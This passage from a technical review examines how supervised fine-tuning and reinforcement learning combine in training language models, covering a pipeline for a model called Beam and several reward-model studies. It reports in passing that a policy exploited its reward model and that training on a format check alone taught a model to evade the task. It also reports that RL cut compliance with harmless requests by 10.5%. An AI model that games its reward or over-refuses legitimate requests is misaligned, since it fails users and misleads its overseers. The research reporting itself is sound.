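Separate stages did better everywhere except on the other subjects with Qwen, where *SRFT* stayed ahead. This weakens the case for joint training in reasoning, but it doesn't settle the dispute about preferences, because a reward model, unlike an answer checker, can become mismatched with the policy. Wiliński and colleagues' results suggest that refitting the scorer during training is worthwhile, and developers can do this without merging the stages.

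### A current pipeline: Beam's alignment teacher

Reflection trained two versions of Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, from the same checkpoint. The agentic teacher specialised in reasoning, coding and other long tasks, while the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Reflection trained each with a short SFT phase and then RL, and merged them in a final stage.

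About 58% of the alignment teacher's SFT examples were the same as the agentic teacher's. Most of the others prepared particular behaviours for RL:

| Behaviour | Share of SFT examples | Reward during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Working with users and tools | 17.3% | 1 if the response meets every criterion, otherwise 0 |
| Open-ended conversation | 15.1% | Generative reward model |
| Using long documents | 3.8% | A judge checks each claim, or a program checks the answer |
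| Following instructions across turns | 2.8% | 1 if the response meets every current instruction, otherwise 0 |
| Safety | 1.6% | A judge checks that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.9% | 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer |
| Identity as an AI assistant | 0.5% | A judge |

The last three rows make up 3% of the examples and 0.2% of the tokens. This little seed data is enough because RL only needs the behaviour to appear sometimes. For instance, the model rarely declined to guess, so Reflection sampled an earlier version 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. If the samples for a question were all refusals or wrong answers, and most were refusals, Reflection used a refusal as a demonstration. About a third of the examples were correct answers, to keep the model from declining every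 question. In RL, answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

To create safety examples for SFT, a model wrote candidate responses with Reflection's policy in its instructions, and a judge removed those that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The SFT examples also omitted the policy, so the trained model had to apply the policy's principles without being shown them.

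Reflection used programs to check responses where it could, but rarely relied on them alone. When a prompt required a certain format, the response had to pass both a Python check and a judge's check that it addressed the request, because training on the Python check alone had taught the model to evade the task. Other prompts came with about 22 written criteria each, and a response earned credit only if it met them all. This worked better than averaging across the criteria, consistent with the results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

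Conversation had no such checks. A generative reward model, which is a language model used to judge responses, compared each response with a fixed one from another model. It rated the response on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better, based on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone. Separate scores for each response had differed too little to be useful. Reflection also subtracted a penalty for length, because the reward model rated long answers too highly.

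Every two weeks, people rated new responses to 200 to 300 prompts, and Reflection used the ratings to recalibrate its judges. Raters valued thorough coverage most at first, but cared more about focus as the model improved. A reward model fitted once to the early ratings would have kept rewarding coverage. Li and colleagues warned about this mismatch, which Reflection handled with fresh labels while keeping the stages separate.

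The pipeline still took several attempts. In the first version, conversation quality peaked early and collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. In the second, quality levelled off early, and in the third it improved throughout. Training on tool tasks that required clarifying questions also made the model ask needless questions in ordinary conversation, until Reflection added penalties for them. People eventually preferred Beam to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.3% of the time.

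The SFT model affected both the initial win rate and how fast the model improved during RL. Better SFT data raised the initial win rate against GLM-5.2 from about 24% to 37%. Rewriting the reasoning in the conversation examples to be shorter and less formulaic did not change the initial score, but the model then improved much faster under the same RL recipe.

On Reflection's safety tests, RL raised correct refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, but lowered compliance with harmless requests by 10.5%. The safety data for RL contained five harmful requests for every harmless one, which may have contributed.

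To merge the teachers, Reflection had a third copy of the model write its own responses and trained its next-token probabilities to match those of the teacher assigned to the task. The alignment teacher supervised all safety and conversation tasks, the agentic teacher supervised all coding, and the two shared instruction following equally. This step used no reward model. Merging restored most of the lost compliance with harmless requests but removed about half the gain in refusals.

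Other recipes divide training differently between SFT and RL. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes SFT on more than 290 billion tokens before RL. Its RL discards failures caused by the software environment, so the policy doesn't learn from errors it didn't make. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA started with a small model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning and did no SFT of its own. It trained the model through eight successive RL runs, using verifiable rewards on about 136,000 tasks.

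### Choices and warning signs

| Choice | What it controls | Sign that it is set wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT | How often good responses turn up in RL | Too little: broken formats and groups with identical rewards. Too much: rising held-out loss and fewer problems solved in many attempts |
| Variety of SFT data | Which methods RL can choose among | RL stalls on one type of problem while others improve |
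| Seed data | Whether RL can find a wanted behaviour at all | The reward for that behaviour stays flat from the start |
| KL weight β | How far the policy moves from the reference model | Too high: the score barely rises. Too low: a learned score rises while human ratings fall |
| Resetting the reference model | Whether the penalty limits total distance or only speed | Too rare: progress stalls as the penalty grows. Too frequent with a learned scorer: responses drift away from anything it was trained on |
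| Entropy control | Variety in the policy's responses | Too weak: near-identical answers. Too strong: stray or incoherent tokens |
| Separate or joint training | Whether the scorer learns from demonstrations and the policy's current output | Separate: the scorer disagrees with fresh human labels. Joint: the fit to demonstrations improves while the reward falls |
| Mix of rewards | Which behaviours spread | A habit rewarded in one task appears where nobody wants it |

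## Can a scorer trained on the same data add anything?

Developers who add a refinement stage expect the scorer to contribute something that SFT could not. A short argument from information theory implies that a scorer trained on the same data can't:

1. The scorer learns what labelers want from a dataset that developers could use to train the policy directly.
2. Processing data can't add information to it.
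3. The policy's own samples bring no new labels, because the scorer rates them and no person does.
4. So training on scored samples can't tell the policy anything about the labelers' wishes that direct training couldn't.

The second step is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Write *W* for what the labelers want, *D* for the dataset and *r* for the scorer. If *r* depends on *W* only through *D*, then

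$$I(W; r) \le I(W; D)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

The argument applies only when the policy and the scorer start from the same network and learn from the same examples. Other scorers have extra information. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human rankings that were not in its SFT model's training data, an answer checker gives every sample a new label, and a commercial model used as a judge adds knowledge from its own training.

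### When both routes lead to the same model

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a policy through a reward model gives the same result as training it directly on the preference data. The direct route uses the policy's log probability, log π(*y*), as the score in the Bradley–Terry loss. The indirect route fits a reward model with the same loss, then runs RL with an entropy bonus of weight 1 in place of the KL penalty.

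Suppose the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of scores. Minimising the same loss then gives both the same best score, so the fitted reward *r*(*y*) is log π̂(*y*), where π̂ is the policy from the direct route. The optimal policy in the RL step is proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)), which equals π̂(*y*), so the RL step recovers the same policy as the direct route.

For example, suppose "Ask her first" and "Go ahead" are the only possible answers, and labelers prefer the first 80% of the time. Direct training models this preference rate as π₁/(π₁ + π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities the model gives the two answers, so it settles at 0.8 and 0.2. A reward model learns a reward gap of log 4 between the answers. RL then makes the first answer four times as likely as the second, which also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

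The proof assumes exact optimisation, a unique optimum and matching sets of scores. It holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses. A second version extends the result to DPO with a reference model, but also assumes that the network can represent the best of all possible policies.

A related theorem covers SPIN, which raises the probability of demonstrations and lowers that of the model's own samples. If the loss is linear, and the samples come from the current policy, the average effect of lowering the samples is zero:

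$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If a model writes one response 30% of the time and another 70%, each sample of the first lowers the first response's raw score by 0.7 units, and each sample of the second raises that same score by 0.3. The average change is 0.3 × (−0.7) + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, so only the push towards the demonstrations remains, which is ordinary SFT. This result holds without matching sets of scores, but it doesn't cover SPIN's usual logistic loss.

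### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then ran an experiment that matched these assumptions as closely as they could. They used the summarisation data from Stiennon and colleagues and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on about 117,000 examples, they trained one copy of the model with DPO on about 93,000 preference pairs and another copy as a reward model on the same pairs.

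In the indirect route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the policy on the best and worst summaries. Both routes started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same optimiser, settings and number of updates, so only the training pairs differed.

Training on scored samples won by roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate, with GPT-4o as the judge, although the theorem predicts a tie. The lead stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of training on scored samples also improved a model already trained with DPO, and helped more than a second pass over the original pairs. That round improved the regularised likelihood objective too, which is computed without GPT-4o, so appealing to the judge's tastes can't fully explain the gains.

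### Five explanations that fell short

On-policy samples might be valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues answer this with the information argument. The reward model that labels the samples learned from the old pairs, and in principle one could use it to compute the best policy without sampling. This is their weakest rebuttal, because it shows only that the samples are redundant for an ideal learner. A network trained for a limited number of steps might still learn more from pairs that resemble its own text.

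DPO letting the policy drift too far from the reference model seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Both routes used the same regularisation, and in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

The scored samples may make optimisation easier. The methods being compared share an optimiser, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation. Redundant examples could still help the search, as extra digits make a sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added scored samples for the prompts in the SFT data, which nearly tripled the training set but barely improved results.

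The original pairs came from many different models, and reward models might also benefit more than policies from that variety. To test this, the team replaced them with pairs that the SFT model had written and GPT-4o had labelled. A round of training on scored samples still improved the DPO model, although this test had no second pass of DPO for comparison. When training started from the SFT model, the indirect route through a reward model only matched DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of samples. The same result would be expected if much of the original lead came from training on the policy's own text.

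Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, which is the remaining alternative explanation for their advantage, but they were also better on familiar ones. With the same data and base network, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than a policy's log probabilities did, and DPO's implied reward was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when each scorer chose the best of many samples. The better generalisation therefore needs its own explanation.

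### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

The remaining explanation relies on a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. A model can learn to judge routes just by seeing that people prefer those that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it must learn the best direction at every point.

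Text has a similar structure. A reward model scores finished responses, while a policy needs the right probability for every token after every prefix, which implicitly requires predicting how each continuation will turn out. The policy therefore has the more complicated function to learn, even if the two networks are the same size.

Neural networks also tend to fit their data with simple functions, so training a reward model tends to produce a simple score. RL then searches only for a policy that is optimal under that score, whereas DPO has to search among all policies, including many that are optimal only for a convoluted score. Swamy and colleagues prove that training a reward model and then running RL finds the maximum likelihood policy among those that are optimal for simple scores, provided that the RL step reaches its optimum exactly and the matching score is among the simple ones.

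This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which limits what a perfect learner could extract from the data. The preference for simple scores comes from the learner, not the data, and it helps only if the labelers' judgements really are simple. The sceptical argument fails at its last step, because an imperfect learner can improve without new information.

Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is simple. When picking the best of many samples, reward models much smaller than the policy did about as well as those of the policy's size, and larger ones did no better.

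#### Cases where the gap should close

If this explanation is right, the indirect route should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues built two such cases.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, so it had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o supplied and ranked the training pairs. A round of scored samples then raised the win rate by at most about one point.

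The other case kept normal summaries but ranked them by ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording with a human reference. Scoring them perfectly would require the reference summary for each post, and copying that reference would already give the best summary. The indirect route brought no improvement here, although there was still room for it, since a second pass of DPO raised the score slightly.

Both predictions came true, which is some evidence, but both results could have other causes. An output of two words leaves little room for any method to help. In the ROUGE-L case, the reward model was trained only on which samples came closer to the references, not on the references themselves, so its scores may have been poor, and a poor scorer would fail whichever of the six explanations is right.

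The account also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, once the examples determine what to write in every situation. The summarisation dataset was evidently far too small to show this.

### Simplicity or wording?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes one piece of this evidence. If DPO's implied reward is inaccurate because the model has to learn to write as well as judge, the model should judge badly on tasks it can't perform.

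One experiment tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard. The implied reward of a 1-billion-parameter policy scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of held-out pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. Yet the policy never generated a valid route. This can happen because the implied reward depends on the ratio between the policy's probability of writing a route and the reference model's. If the reference model writes a valid route once in a billion attempts, doubling that probability raises the score but still produces almost no valid routes.

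Razin and colleagues blame wording instead. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. A policy raises its score for a response by making the particular tokens in it more likely, sometimes making synonyms less likely. In one test, models learned to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both kinds of scorer were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models stayed perfect, while the implied rewards were right only 2% of the time.

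The contrast was milder on UltraFeedback. These are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Responses being compared | Ordinary reward model | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

No one has yet explained the reversal in the last row. Razin and colleagues accept that the generation–verification gap may still explain differences between the trained policies. Their results show only that the scorers' accuracy is not evidence for that explanation.

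*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves, for one example, that a reward model can learn more accurately than DPO from the same comparisons when the reward depends on few features. Each response in the example has two tokens, and the reward for the first depends on only *k* of *d* features. With *n* comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks roughly as *k* log *d*/*n*. For DPO, no estimator can do better than about *d*/*n* once *n* is large, because the score DPO learns for the first token has to include the reward available from the second, which can depend on every feature.

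With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, *k* log *d* is about 345, so the reward model would have about a third of DPO's error, ignoring constants. But the proof covers only two tokens, and it assumes an estimator built to look for a few important features.

The same work shows that training a reward model first can also give worse results than DPO. In experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large on safety data, a reward model followed by RL did better than DPO when the reward was accurate and half of the policy's layers were frozen. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but only the last layers of the reward model were. The sceptical argument is therefore right that a weak scorer loses information.

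Newer results fit the idea that models judge better than they write, though none holds the data fixed. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), RL with a 20-billion-parameter learned verifier beat SFT on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model, but the verifier's pretraining was an extra source of knowledge. In *ReSyn* (2026), a model wrote synthetic reasoning tasks. RL on these tasks improved a benchmark score by about 14% with rewards computed by code, and by about 4% with rewards based on the model's own answers. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on comparisons of their own responses. The trained models' win rate against versions without this training rose with model size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, but this comparison does not include SFT.

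### Does RL select, restore or generalise?

Other accounts come mostly from tasks where each sampled answer is checked. The check gives each sample a new label, so the information argument doesn't apply. These accounts still help explain what RL does with a reliable score.

#### Selecting among existing methods

In the arithmetic experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, RL mainly selected among the forward and backward methods that SFT had taught. SFT covered problems with two to five steps, and the table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine:

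| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 2–5 steps | 18.4% | 48.0% | 60.0% |
| SFT, then RL on 6–9 steps | 50.8% | 58.3% | 95.7% |

RL on easy problems helped only the model that had two methods to choose from. That model learned to match methods to problems within about 40 updates. Training on harder problems produced a second, slower gain, as the model became better at carrying out each method. On problems suited to working backwards, the backward-only model's score rose from 38.9% to 96.0%.

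*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that the outcome depends heavily on earlier training. When trained on few problems or with noisy rewards, Qwen models generalised in mathematics and science, where their pretraining was strong. They failed on graph problems, and Llama models failed in all three fields.

#### Repairing the damage from SFT

Jin and colleagues conclude that RL restores what excessive SFT has damaged. In their card game with changed rules, Qwen's accuracy peaked at 19.67% early in SFT, fell to 17.09% as SFT continued, and returned to 19.66% after RL. Llama lost more accuracy and recovered about three-quarters of the loss. Neither model exceeded its best SFT checkpoint, so on this measure stopping SFT early would have done as well.

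Restoration can't explain Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results, because they started RL from the best SFT checkpoint and the model trained with both methods still doubled its accuracy. The two studies' results may differ because Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on the harder problems that they tested, while Jin and colleagues tested rules that the model had not practised.

RL after SFT doesn't always restore what was lost, either. *RLSR* reuses the SFT data to compute a reward. A response scores higher the closer its meaning is to that of the human response, as measured by a separate embedding model. On one dataset, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 25.0 to 20.0, and RL then lowered it further, to between 17.4 and 18.3. RL did help in open-ended conversation. On another dataset, the same model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RL alone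 and 30.7% after both. This is close to the comparison needed to test the sceptical argument, except that the embedding model supplied outside knowledge about which texts mean the same thing.

#### Generalising further

The card game comes from a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, who concluded that SFT memorises while RL generalises. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much further RL generalises once SFT has done its work. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training runs, using 1,200 tasks with perfect demonstrations and a program that gave partial credit. These are average scores out of 100:

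| Test problems | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 30.9 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 32.5 |
| New variants | 34.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 37.0 |

For the two types of problem chosen in advance, RL added 0.22 points on familiar problems, which is compatible with no effect. It added 0.33 points on new variants, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.68. This weakly supports the claim that RL generalises further.

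Sagtani and Garg suspect that the errors left after SFT gave GRPO little to learn from, because all three of the model's attempts got the same score on more than half of the imperfectly solved problems. The RL run was also short, with 60 updates and about 7,700 responses, and it used only one seed. Limozin and colleagues' mathematics runs gained far more from RL after SFT, so the tiny effect is not typical.

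Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, add that RL changes the model less than SFT does. On mathematics, SFT changed the weights by 6.5 units, SFT on the model's own correct samples by 2.36 and RL by 0.78. When they merged the weights of models trained for different tasks, the SFT model's instruction-following score fell from 63.9 to 47.5, while the RL model's stayed at 90.0. The RL model's much higher score before merging is more likely due to a reward that checked the instructions than to the smaller change in weights.

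### What this means for aligned and unaligned labels

With perfect learning and β = 1, a scorer trained on aligned and unaligned responses gives the same model as SFT on the aligned responses alone. Any practical gain depends on what real networks learn easily.

A scorer should help if a simple principle separates the two kinds of response. "Get the owner's permission" settles the question about the neighbour's flat and thousands of others, however people phrase the answers. If the labels instead depend on the details of each case, judging is more like the ROUGE-L task, and there is no simple rule for the scorer to learn. Swamy and colleagues' account predicts a modest benefit, because one-sentence moral replies require more planning than two-word summaries but less than full summaries.

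The wording problem is a separate reason to use a scorer. Penalising "Go ahead, just clean up before she gets back" in the policy may do little about "She'll never notice", and might even make it more likely. A reward model is more likely to mark down both. But Razin and colleagues' figures give no reason to expect an advantage on subjects far from the training data.

In the closest test on safety labels, Shi and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs in which one response was marked safer. With fewer pairs, the ordinary reward model predicted the labels better than DPO's implied reward. The test measured the scorers' accuracy, not the safety of the text a policy would write.

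None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the matter for aligned and unaligned labels. It would start from one SFT checkpoint and one labelled dataset. Some runs would use the labels directly, by filtering, by marking each response or by penalising the unaligned ones. Another would train a classifier on the same records from the same checkpoint, then train the policy on samples that the classifier had scored. All the runs would get the same number of updates, and people would rate the final responses without knowing their source. Varying the data would then help to separate the explanations:

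| Explanation | What should happen to the scorer's lead |
|---|---|
| Judging is simpler than writing | It grows with response length and shrinks as labels accumulate |
| Policies learn wording, scorers learn meaning | It shrinks when the dataset includes many paraphrases of each response |
| On-policy samples help in themselves | It shrinks when the labelled responses come from the SFT model |
| RL selects existing behaviour | It appears only where the SFT model sometimes writes an aligned response |
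| RL repairs overtraining | It disappears in a comparison with an earlier SFT checkpoint |

One more run that replaced the classifier's scores with fresh human labels on the policy's samples would show how much the lack of new information reduces performance.
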